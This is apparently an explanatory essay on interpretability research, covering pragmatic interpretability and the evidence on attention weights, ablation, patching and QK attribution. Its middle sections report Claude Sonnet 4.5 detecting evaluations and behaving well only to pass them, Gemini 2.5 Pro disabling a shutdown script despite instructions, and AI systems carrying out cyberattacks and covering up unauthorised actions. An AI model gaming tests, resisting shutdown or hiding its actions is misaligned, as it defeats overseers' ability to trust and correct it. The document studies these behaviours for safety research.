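Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that raises the probability of "John" for questions about both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention John, so someone who had only that description wouldn't know that the neuron makes "John" more likely.

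Even a perfect label for this neuron would not explain the model's answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model scores "John" 4 points above "Luke" before converting the scores into probabilities, and that this neuron supplied 1 of those points. If these are the only two candidates, switching the neuron off lowers the probability of "John" from 0.98 to 0.95. The model still answers "John" because other components supplied the other 3 points. A full explanation has to include those components and what activated each one.

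A prediction can involve a very large number of components. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the research group inneratom-ai (2026) tested how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active per token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire paper. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in all four families of dense models (those not divided into experts) that the group tested. inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's test had left one always-active expert untouched. With that expert counted, the Goodfire model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. The group has yet to publish its planned test of the 90% figure.

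Cammarata's audit and the companion paper's measurements also concern neurons, not attention heads. Suppose the people in a conversation name the Titanic once and then call it "the ship" for several pages. The Titanic neuron might fire at "the ship" because attention heads carried information there from the earlier name, or from a remark about an iceberg. The neuron's label would be the same in both cases, so researchers would have to trace the heads, or change the words and run the model again, to find out which words the model used.

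As for training sources, recursive generalization does at least describe how a neuron developed. Researchers can compare copies of a model saved during training to find out roughly when an "iy" neuron began to respond to "diy". Shone and Dunlap similarly compared fine-tuned models with their original versions to find the neurons behind a newly trained behaviour. Such comparisons can link a change to a period or stage of training, but they don't show which of the huge number of documents processed in that time caused it.

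## The view that partial understanding is the right aim

Some leading researchers no longer judge success by whether they can fully explain a model. They want to answer particular questions, such as why a model resisted being shut down, well enough to act on the answers. Others think researchers pay too much attention to the finished model and should study how training produced it.

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to hope for full understanding. In a September 2025 interview, quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said the idea "hasn't really panned out". He could not see researchers learning enough to give the robust guarantees some people want from the field.

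### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now picks problems that matter for making future AI safe and tries whatever methods might solve them on current models.

The team was disappointed with the progress of the more ambitious work, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still made large errors when they reconstructed a model's activity, and the errors showed no sign of going away. Causal experiments were hard to interpret because components can take over from one another. Models had begun to write long chains of reasoning, use software tools and react to the results, and an explanation of one next-token prediction covers very little of that. The team preferred work that would produce useful results soon,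 because current models had started to behave in ways worth investigating and because it thought artificial general intelligence might be only two to five years away. It still considers full reverse-engineering "one bet among several".

Its main example comes from Anthropic's usual tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developers didn't intend. When Anthropic ran them on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate unexpectedly fell to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. A team led by Jack Lindsey responded with a steering vector. To make one, researchers record a model's activity on two contrasting prompts, such as one that looks like a test and one that doesn't, and subtract the second record from the first. The result is a direction, v, that roughly represents "this is a test". They then run the model with x −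 cv in place of its normal activity x, where c sets the strength of the change. With this vector subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time.

The vector came from a single pair of prompts, yet sparse autoencoders did no better. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the case to argue for trying simple methods first. Lindsey's team understood very little of what was happening inside Sonnet 4.5, but it discovered that the tests were misleading.

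The 8% figure needs care because interfering with a model's activity might cause misbehaviour as well as reveal it. Google DeepMind calls this a core difficulty. One check is to subtract unrelated directions of the same size and see whether the model misbehaves as often. The experiment also doesn't explain why the model misbehaved in those 8% of cases.

### How the team measures progress

Google DeepMind's researchers think it is easy to fool oneself in this field, and they use their own work on sparse autoencoders as an example. They spent much of 2024 on the method and judged it by how accurately it could reconstruct a model's activity from a given number of active features. The accuracy improved, but nobody could say how much was enough or what a researcher could do with it. They learned far more when they tried the autoencoders on practical tasks, with mixed results.

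The team now starts with what it calls a North Star, a goal that would help with future models. It then chooses a proxy task, a test on current models that shows whether the work is getting closer to that goal. For example, one group of researchers can train a hidden objective into a model and ask a second group to find it. Another proxy task is to predict which small change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. The team gives open-ended exploration about two weeks before asking whether it has produced anything testable.

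*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an investigation that made progress on explaining a model's behaviour without looking inside the model. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve a series of maths problems on a computer and told it that the computer would shut down before it finished. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes it did, even after an instruction to let the shutdown happen. The researchers read its chain of thought, the reasoning it wrote before acting, and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

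This is a good explanation of the behaviour in terms of the context. It identifies the conflicting instructions as the cause, and changing them changed the behaviour. The researchers could rule out a more sinister motive without knowing which attention heads carried the instructions forward or which training documents made the model inclined to finish its task.

### Anthropic's new priorities

A year later Anthropic announced a similar change. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the company's interpretability team had historically tried to understand models fully. Over the past year it had moved towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

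Lindsey's team wants monitors that read a model's internal activity directly, partly because written reasoning may be getting less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The other main reason is a series of incidents in which Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey writes that investigations of these incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which factors in the context drove its decision. An investigator needs to know what the model used on one occasion, which is a much smaller task than explaining everything it can do.

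In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a list of numbers from the residual stream in words, and a second copy to rebuild the numbers from the description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about the activity. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. However, the training does not reward descriptions for being true, and the researchers used other methods to check what they found.

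Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes patterns of activity that are each linked to a word. A pattern can be active even if the model never writes the word, and when someone asks Claude what it is thinking about, its answer tends to match the active patterns. These patterns describe the model at a higher level than neurons do.

OpenAI has also investigated a single behaviour in this way. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes taking 35 pairs of answers from a misaligned model, each with a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. The researchers estimated how much each internal feature contributed to the answers and picked the 100 features with the largest difference in contribution between the bad and good answers. Many of these were related to words such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "hacker".

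Lindsey's team and Google DeepMind's differ somewhat in method. Lindsey prefers to explore a strange behaviour freely until the cause becomes clear, and finds objective tasks useful mainly as a final check. But neither team claims to have finished the original project.

### Looking for the explanation in training

Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) called the study of a model's components "bottom-up" and proposed a complementary "top-down" approach, which starts from something a model does and works back towards its causes. This approach could directly examine abilities such as reasoning and role-playing, which appear only in large models, where studying every component is hardest.

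The researchers used influence functions to estimate which training examples contributed most to an answer. They reasoned that if a model produced answers by splicing together pieces of its training text, the most influential examples should contain nearly the same sentences. If it had learned more general concepts, the examples should share a theme with the answer but not its wording. The method could also estimate how a document's influence was distributed across the model's layers. Anthropic hoped this would eventually lead researchers to the neurons and circuits responsible, so that the two approaches would "meet in the middle".

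Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a broader case for studying training. They complain that when a model behaves badly, developers usually "fix it in post", a film-making phrase for leaving a problem until after the shoot. For example, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 responded to prompts such as "CEO" mostly with pictures of white men, OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but didn't remove the model's bias.

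According to Biderman and colleagues, interpretability researchers mostly ask why a model gave a certain output for a certain input, when the more scientific question is why it developed that behaviour. An answer to the first question may apply to only one set of parameters, but an explanation of how training produced the behaviour could apply to every model trained in a similar way. They cite a 2024 study led by Curt Tigges, which found that high-level mechanisms were consistent across model sizes and stages of training, but that the neurons involved changed considerably. A statement such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" may therefore be true of only one model.

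Studying training can also show that something easy to interpret is unimportant. Some image models contain neurons that respond to only one class of object, and studying these neurons once seemed a promising way to understand the models. Experiments then showed that the neurons made the models perform worse, and a 2023 study found that they were left over from an early stage of training.

Biderman and colleagues would measure progress by whether researchers can predict a property of a model before training ends, intervene when training is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the properties they want. Researchers have been less successful at predicting specific properties than at predicting loss. For example, nobody can yet say which passages a large model will memorise before training it in full. Accurate prediction wouldn't prove understanding, because, as the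 paper acknowledges, someone could fit a curve to past training runs without knowing what causes the pattern.

This programme also has a practical problem, because its best experiments compare many training runs, which is feasible only with small models. In one such study, researchers changed when a language model developed an internal representation of syntax, and confirmed that the model's grammar improved as a result. Developers are unlikely to retrain a commercial model hundreds of times to find the origin of a single behaviour.

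### What a partial account can miss

A developer who answers questions one at a time may never ask about the behaviour that turns out to matter, and a list of solved cases doesn't show how many remain. As testingthewaters recalled, the original aim was to anticipate harmful behaviour, even in models that nobody had built yet.

Ordinary testing has the same weakness. Suppose auditors run 1,000 conversations and find no misbehaviour. If those conversations are typical of real use, the auditors can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%, because a model that misbehaved more often would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. At a million conversations a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures a day. If the danger lies in situations unlike any of the tests, the calculation doesn't apply. In principle, a complete account of the model could rule out misbehaviour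 in those situations.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 post, adds that practical tests can lead researchers to neglect understanding. Interpretability tools have to compete with methods that don't look inside the model, so the research that survives is whatever outperforms those methods, whether or not it explains anything. The post uses natural language autoencoders as an example, because their descriptions can contain made-up thoughts that match what a monitor is looking for, and nobody can trace which part of the model's activity produced a description.

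A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Google DeepMind's team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries, and thinks some researchers should do it. But the team expects too many to choose it because they enjoy it.

The pragmatic researchers' best reply is that useful questions can be answered and checked one at a time. The explanation of Gemini's behaviour, for example, led to a correct prediction. Researchers can even measure what they miss, to some extent, by planting hidden goals in models and counting how many the auditors find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that agents equipped with natural language autoencoders were better than other agents at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Planted problems may be easier to find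 than natural ones, so a good score on them is limited reassurance. Still, a complete account doesn't exist yet, and developers have to decide now whether to release their models. The pragmatic approach seems right for those decisions, as long as nobody treats a successful audit as proof that a model is safe.

### Points of fact in dispute

The disagreement between these views is partly about what to aim for, which evidence alone can't settle. But it also depends on several matters of fact:

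- **How much of a model's computation researchers can explain.** Cammarata thinks most neurons are already legible, while Google DeepMind thinks near-complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach.
- **Whether explanations hold in new situations.** Tigges and colleagues found that short descriptions predict much of what neurons do. Biderman and colleagues want to know whether such explanations survive unusual inputs and a new training run.
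- **Whether attention weights identify the words a model used.** If they do, developers can read the answer directly from the numbers they already have. Otherwise they need experiments that change the context or the model's internal activity.
- **Whether anyone can trace an answer to particular training documents.** The top-down approach works only if estimates of influence are accurate.
- **Whether a model's own account of its reasoning is reliable.** Gemini's written reasoning led researchers to the right explanation, but Lindsey expects such reasoning to reveal less as models improve.

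## Whether attention weights show what a model uses

An attention map shows a head's weights, often by shading words in the text more darkly the more weight they received. People understandably took these maps for explanations. The weights are exact numbers from inside the model, they sum to 1, and each belongs to a particular position in the text, so they look like a division of credit. Some heads also follow patterns that a linguist would recognise. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts how researchers found such heads in BERT, a 2018 transformer that reads a whole passage at once instead of predicting the next token. The heads linked "baked" to its object "cake" and "her" to "lawyer". *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks*, a 2026 monograph, still lists interpretability among the advantages of attention, on the grounds that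 the weights show which positions the model treats as relevant.

### Different attention, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights show what a model uses, because they knew of no earlier formal test. They mostly used recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. The tasks included judging film reviews, detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries and answering questions about news articles.

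They first checked whether the words with high weights were the ones that mattered to the prediction. They deleted each word in turn, ranked the words by how much the prediction changed, and compared this ranking with the ranking by attention weight. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For film reviews, τ averaged about 0.3, so the rankings agreed on roughly 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. When the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, τ was 0.05 for one class and 0.14 for the other.

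Another measure, the sensitivity of the output to a tiny change in each word, gave a τ of 0.37 for the film reviews. With a much simpler network that processed each word separately, τ rose to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network caused the weaker correlation, because what it stores at one word can already include information from all the others.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the model alone. In one film review, the model put a lot of attention on "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights at random changed that probability by a median of only 0.006. They also used a computer search to find weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the prediction almost the same. The search found a set that favoured "was" instead of "waste", and the output was still 0.01.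 They argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the prediction.

To measure how far apart two sets of weights α and β were, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(α, β) = ½ Σ αᵢ ln(αᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ βᵢ ln(βᵢ/mᵢ), where mᵢ = (αᵢ + βᵢ)/2

This measure is 0 for identical weights. It reaches its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69, if one set puts all its weight on "waste" and the other puts all its weight on "was". The search got close to the maximum for many texts. The main exception was the diabetes task. When the model detected the disease, changing the weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the summary revealed the diagnosis.

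### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained model had produced these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had disconnected the weights from the part of the network that computes them, then chosen new ones separately for each text, which made alternatives easy to find. For example, if three words contribute scores of 2, 1 and 0, putting all the weight on the second word gives a total of 1, and so does splitting it evenly between the first and third. An average film review in the data had 179 tokens, so Jain and Wallace could adjust 179 weights while holding only one number steady.

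Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests on the same kind of network. They replaced the learned weights with equal ones to see whether the task needed attention at all. They retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance. They also trained a complete "adversarial" model to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible across all the texts. Finally, they gave various sets of weights to a simple network that looks at each word without its neighbours, reasoning that weights that identify important words should help it.

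The table gives F1 scores, which take account of both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Original model | Same model, equal weights | Simple network, original weights | Simple network, adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Short opinions | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

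On two further tasks, sorting news and newsgroup posts by topic, equal weights did almost as well as learned ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both tasks, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On three of the four remaining tasks, the simple network did poorly with the adversarial weights. For film reviews, it scored 0.863 with equal weights and lower with the adversarial ones. The original weights therefore carried information about which words mattered.

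But the adversarial models did exist. For film reviews, one matched the original's predictions to within 0.014 on average, while its attention diverged from the original's by 0.405. This is less extreme than what Jain and Wallace found, but the difference in attention is still large for almost no difference in output. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that it should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation. The effect may be strongest when the output is a yes or no. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different attention in question answering and in judging whether one sentence follows from another.

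Serrano and Smith (2019) found in *Is Attention Interpretable?* that setting the largest attention weight to zero left the model's decision unchanged in the vast majority of cases.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on what people want from an explanation. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a human reader, and faithful if it identifies what the model used. An attention map that highlights "waste" in a negative review is plausible whether or not the word affected the prediction. Researchers can check plausibility by asking people, but they need to run an experiment on the model to check faithfulness.

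Kadem and Zheng describe two such checks. Removing the parts that an explanation marks as important should change the result a lot, and removing the other parts should change it very little. Redundancy complicates both checks, because if a review contains "waste", "boring" and "awful", deleting any one of them may change nothing even though the model used all three.

The distinction settles much of the 2019 dispute. Jain and Wallace asked about faithfulness, and their evidence showed that it shouldn't be assumed. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that weights can be informative without fully explaining a prediction. But both papers studied small classifiers with one attention layer. A current language model has thousands of attention heads across dozens of layers, so a high weight can be misleading in several more ways.

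### What a weight leaves out

An attention head multiplies each position's weight by that position's value vector, the list of numbers the head copies from there. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09 to the head's output. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5, more than five times as long. Judging by the weights alone would therefore misidentify which word added more to the output.

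Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the length of each vector in BERT after an attention head had transformed it. In one head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Earlier researchers had been puzzled that BERT gave high weights to the marker that separates two passages, although changing those weights didn't affect its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker's vectors tended to be shortest where its weights were highest, so it contributed little. BERT also gave common words shorter vectors than rare ones, without giving them lower weights. Multiplying weight by length is therefore a better measure than weight alone, but it's still incomplete, because two long vectors can cancel out and later layers may not use what a head adds.

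Another problem is that a position can hold information from words other than its own. By the later layers, earlier heads may have copied the name "Titanic" to the position of "ship", so a head that attends there isn't necessarily using the word "ship" itself.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, studied articles, prepositions and punctuation in small text-generating models. In OPT-1.3B, replacing the prepositions before a word usually damaged the prediction of that word more than replacing the same number of content words. If these tokens were useful because of the attention they received, more attention should have helped. The researchers raised the average attention on them by 16 to 24% by adding a constant to their scores before the softmax. Performance did not change in GPT-2 or a small Llama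 model, and seemed to get worse in a larger Llama model. In OPT-1.3B, gains and losses cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya concluded that the tokens matter because of the information stored at their positions. Their conclusion is reasonable, but they ran the Llama tests with only two random seeds, and they averaged over all heads, which could hide a few where attention does matter.

### Attention sinks

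A head's weights must sum to 1 even when the text contains nothing useful to copy. Many heads then put most of their weight on the first token, which in many models is a marker that opens every text and has no meaning of its own. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that in a typical prompt Llama 3.1 405B put almost 80% of its attention there.

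One attention head in Google's Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the opening marker. The marker has the shortest value vector in the example and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head does almost nothing until an apostrophe appears. The marker would therefore dominate the head's attention map for most of a text, even though the head would be more or less switched off during that time.

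Researchers disagree about whether sinks are useful. Barbero and colleagues think they stop deep models from blending tokens together too much. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt to Gemma 7B, the effect spread much further through the model without the opening marker. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) treats heads that attend mainly to the first token as redundant. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) disputes this for the BLOOM models. It attributes the problem to how those models encode word positions and reports that the heads can be repaired to do useful work. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites evidence that the sink carries information about the input as a whole. None of these accounts would justify saying that 80% of an answer came from the first token.

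### Removing whole heads

Every head produces a full set of weights, even if the model can do without it, so the total weight in a head's attention map doesn't show whether the head is dispensable. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, switched off the 96 heads in one part of an English-to-French translation model, one at a time. Only eight of these removals made a statistically significant difference to translation quality, and four of the eight improved it.

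But Michel and colleagues could remove only about 20% of the translation model's heads together, far fewer than all 88, before performance fell sharply. In BERT, they could remove about 40%.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed far more heads by continuing to train an English-to-Russian model with a penalty for each head it kept. The training removed 38 of the 48 heads in the encoder, the part that processes the English sentence. The model's score fell by only 0.15 on BLEU, a 100-point scale of similarity to human translations. The remaining heads could adapt during the extra training, so this doesn't show that the original model made no use of the 38 removed heads.

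Voita and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence in favour of attention maps. Heads that concentrated their weight on single tokens were mostly the ones a separate method rated as important, and many had an obvious function, such as attending to the next word or linking a verb to its object. The clear exception was the most important head in the first layer. It tended to pick out the rarest words in a sentence, but its largest weights were low on average, so a search for strong attention would have missed it.

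### Ablation and patching

Ablation means switching off a component to see what changes. The simplest version sets the component's output to zero, but the rest of the model may never receive a zero there in normal use, so any damage could come from the unusual input rather than from losing the component. Researchers therefore often substitute the component's average output, or its output on a different prompt.

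Activation patching overwrites some of a model's internal activity during one run with activity saved from a run on a different prompt (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher saves the output of one attention head from the first run and uses it to replace that head's output in the second. If this makes "Paris" more likely, the head carries information that helps determine the city.

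Researchers usually report the share of the difference that the patch restores. Suppose the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome" is 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and −4 on the Colosseum prompt. If patching the head raises the −4 to 2, the patch restores (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)), or 75%, of the difference. This calculation does not use the head's attention weights. To test whether it matters which tokens the head attends to, a researcher can patch only the weights and keep the value vectors from the Colosseum run.

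Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that patching results can change considerably with the choice of measure and the way researchers alter the prompt. The Colosseum comparison, for example, can't detect a head that only registers that the next word should be a city, because that head does the same thing in both runs. A patching result is evidence about one contrast between prompts, and *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats Heimersheim and Nanda's warning against treating it as a complete explanation.

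Backup components can also hide the effect of an ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in GPT-2 small. For the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads help the model predict "Mary", which it scores 2.57 points above "John". Removing all three changes that margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the heads' separate effects would suggest.

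Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring each head's effect before and after removing the main heads and looking for effects that grow. Given one known backup and one other head, this method ranks the backup higher about 94% of the time. The best method that examined only the intact model did so about 67% of the time. Someone has to identify the main heads first, which is much harder for an ordinary chatbot answer than for a sentence about Mary and John.

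### Two reassessments from 2026

In a review with no experiments of their own, Kadem and Zheng argue that attention maps are useful for forming hypotheses, but that testing them requires interventions on heads. The most practical evidence they cite is a 2025 study led by Basile, in which suppressing 32 heads associated with toxic language reduced toxic output by 34 to 51%, much more than suppressing random heads did. Their argument is sound, but the review is unreliable on details. They write that Michel and colleagues could remove 70 to 90% of BERT's heads with little loss, but the original paper reported 40%. They also describe heads that attend to neighbouring words as among the least important in Voita and colleagues' model, but Voita and colleagues ranked them among the most important.

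Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, did run experiments. They had hoped to use attention to study how models represent abstraction, such as the relation between "Labradoodle" and "dog". Before trusting the maps, they tested whether the activity at each position still corresponded to the original word in later layers. By the middle layers, its similarity to the word's starting vector had dropped substantially. They also shuffled the words' vectors, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores, and the maps still looked linguistically structured. (The other half of the paper criticises a method for reading word meanings from vectors, which performed almost as well after the researchers replaced correct categories with random ones.)

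The paper gives no figures for its attention experiments, so it's hard to tell how quickly the words' identities faded or how convincing the scrambled maps were. The finding fits with that of Méloux and colleagues, who obtained plausible explanations from networks with random parameters. But Abdelhalim and colleagues overstate the result when they say that attention-based explanations collapsed. Because of mixing, attention to a position doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses the word there, but a head can still have a consistent function that ablation or patching confirms, as the heads that supply "Mary" do.

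### What a developer can infer from an attention map

An attention map shows exactly how a head divided its attention. A weight near zero usually means the head took almost nothing directly from that position, but the model may still have used the word there, because another head could have copied its information to another position. If a head behaves the same way across thousands of texts, for example by attending to the previous word 90% of the time, the developer has a good hypothesis about its function.

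A high attention weight on a word doesn't prove that the word caused the answer, and similar attention weights can accompany opposite results. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a model that had been told not to use a particular word. In the hardest cases, average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. Average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 either way. A developer could not have told the successes from the failures using these averages alone.

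Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot how long they have to return a coat, and it answers "30 days". The developer finds an attention head that puts a weight of 0.6 on "30" in the returns policy. That is a reason to suspect that the model used the policy, but changing the policy to "45 days" and running the model again is a much better test. If the chatbot now answers "45 days", it used that passage, although the developer still won't know why the head attended there. If it still answers "30 days", the figure probably came from elsewhere in the context or from training, despite the high attention weight.

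## Whether researchers can explain why a model attends where it does

Confirming that a chatbot used a passage doesn't explain why an attention head attended to it. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues wrote in *Progress on Attention*, an informal 2025 update from Anthropic, that their biggest remaining question about attention was why models attend where they do.

Researchers have made progress since then, mostly in explaining why an attention head attends where it does in a single text. Describing what a head does across all the text a model might process is harder, because many heads have several functions. Such descriptions can also be tested by using them to predict where a head will attend in new text, and some plausible ones fail.

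### Induction heads

The best-known explanation of this sort concerns induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the context. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", an induction head at the second "Aunt" attends to "Sally" and makes the model more likely to predict "Sally" next. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) credits the discovery to Olsson and colleagues and explains that the mechanism requires two attention heads.

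First, a head in an earlier layer attends from "Sally" to the token before it and copies to "Sally" the information that this token was "Aunt". The induction head then computes a query at the second "Aunt" that matches the key of any position holding that information. It therefore attends to "Sally", and its OV circuit copies the name.

This account describes an algorithm, but it doesn't say which features make the query and the key match in a large model.

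### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a method called QK attribution to find the features that lead a model to attend where it does. They work at Anthropic, where researchers had earlier mapped how features influence one another but had taken the attention weights as given.

Leaving out the division by √dₖ, a head's score for one earlier position, before the softmax, is

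score = x_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_k

where x_q is the residual stream at the current position and x_k is the residual stream at the earlier one. The formula is bilinear, which means that if x_q and x_k are each a sum of parts, the score is the sum of the results for every pair of parts. With a sparse autoencoder's features as the parts, this gives

score ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ(x_q) fⱼ(x_k) (dᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K dⱼ)

As before, f is a feature's strength and d is its direction. Feature i is at the current position and feature j at the earlier one. The part in brackets is a fixed number that measures how strongly this head responds to the pair. The full version adds terms for the autoencoder's constant and its errors, which make the sum exact.

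Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and a friend called Tom, and an attention head at a later "Aunt" must select one of the two names. In this example, two features are active at "Aunt" and two at "Sally". Their strengths are in brackets, and all the numbers are invented.

| Feature at "Aunt" | Feature at "Sally" | Head's response to the pair | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name comes next (2) | First name (1) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
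| A name comes next (2) | Name of an aunt or uncle (2) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Aunt or uncle (1) | First name (1) | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Aunt or uncle (1) | Name of an aunt or uncle (2) | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The contributions add up to 3.0, and two thirds of that comes from the last pair. "Tom" has only the "first name" feature, so its score is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. If these are the only two candidates, the softmax gives "Sally" a weight of 0.92 and "Tom" 0.08. Researchers can test this breakdown by removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from "Sally", which should lower its score to 0.6 and make the head divide its attention equally between the two names.

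In a real model the list of pairs could be very long, since 100 active features at each position would form 10,000 pairs. But *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calculated the head's response to every pair in a similar set of features and found the interactions quite sparse, so a researcher may learn a good deal from the few largest terms.

### Aunt Sally and the multiple-choice question

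When Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older commercial model, the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it continued with "Sally". Anthropic's earlier method had shown only that the model copied the name from the first "Sally". QK attribution showed that the heads responsible combined two rules of thumb, attending to any name and especially to the names of aunts and uncles.

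To test whether the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature on "Sally" directed the model's attention, the researchers picked the 3 to 10% of heads that carried most of the information between the two positions. They removed the feature only from the calculation of where those heads attend, so the heads could still copy the same information if they attended to "Sally". The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts, which is good evidence that the feature had been directing the attention.

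In a variation with "Aunt Mary Sue", two matches operated independently. At the second "Mary", a feature for "Mary" matched a feature for the token after "Mary", while features for the names of aunts and uncles matched each other. The same heads also tended to attend to names in general.

In the multiple-choice case, the model answered "B" when asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The heads that carried this answer attended to option B because a "correct answer" feature was active there. These heads always attended more to correct answers, and did so more strongly when another feature indicated that the model was about to answer a multiple-choice question. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" feature on option B or, in further runs, added it to A or C, the model's answer changed, as their explanation implied.

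The researchers could explain how the model found the letter of the option it had marked as correct, but not how it determined that 1945 was correct. They found that features for 1945 and for the end of the war contributed to marking that option, but they couldn't trace the process further because the autoencoder's errors hid the information arriving from other tokens.

Kamath and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers yes or no when asked whether a banana is yellow. They found that one set of attention heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted together, and another set did so when they clashed. They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with "yellow", but found no clear evidence of this. Adding a "red" feature to the query while weakening "yellow" changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads also seemed to distinguish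 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

### What QK attribution leaves out

QK attribution explains the attention score at one position, but the attention weight there also depends on the scores at other positions. If the invented text had also mentioned an Aunt Jane with the same features as Sally, the breakdown for "Sally" would still add up to 3.0, but its weight would fall from 0.92 to 0.48. The method can calculate the scores for all positions, including negative contributions, but researchers have to find the important competing positions by hand.

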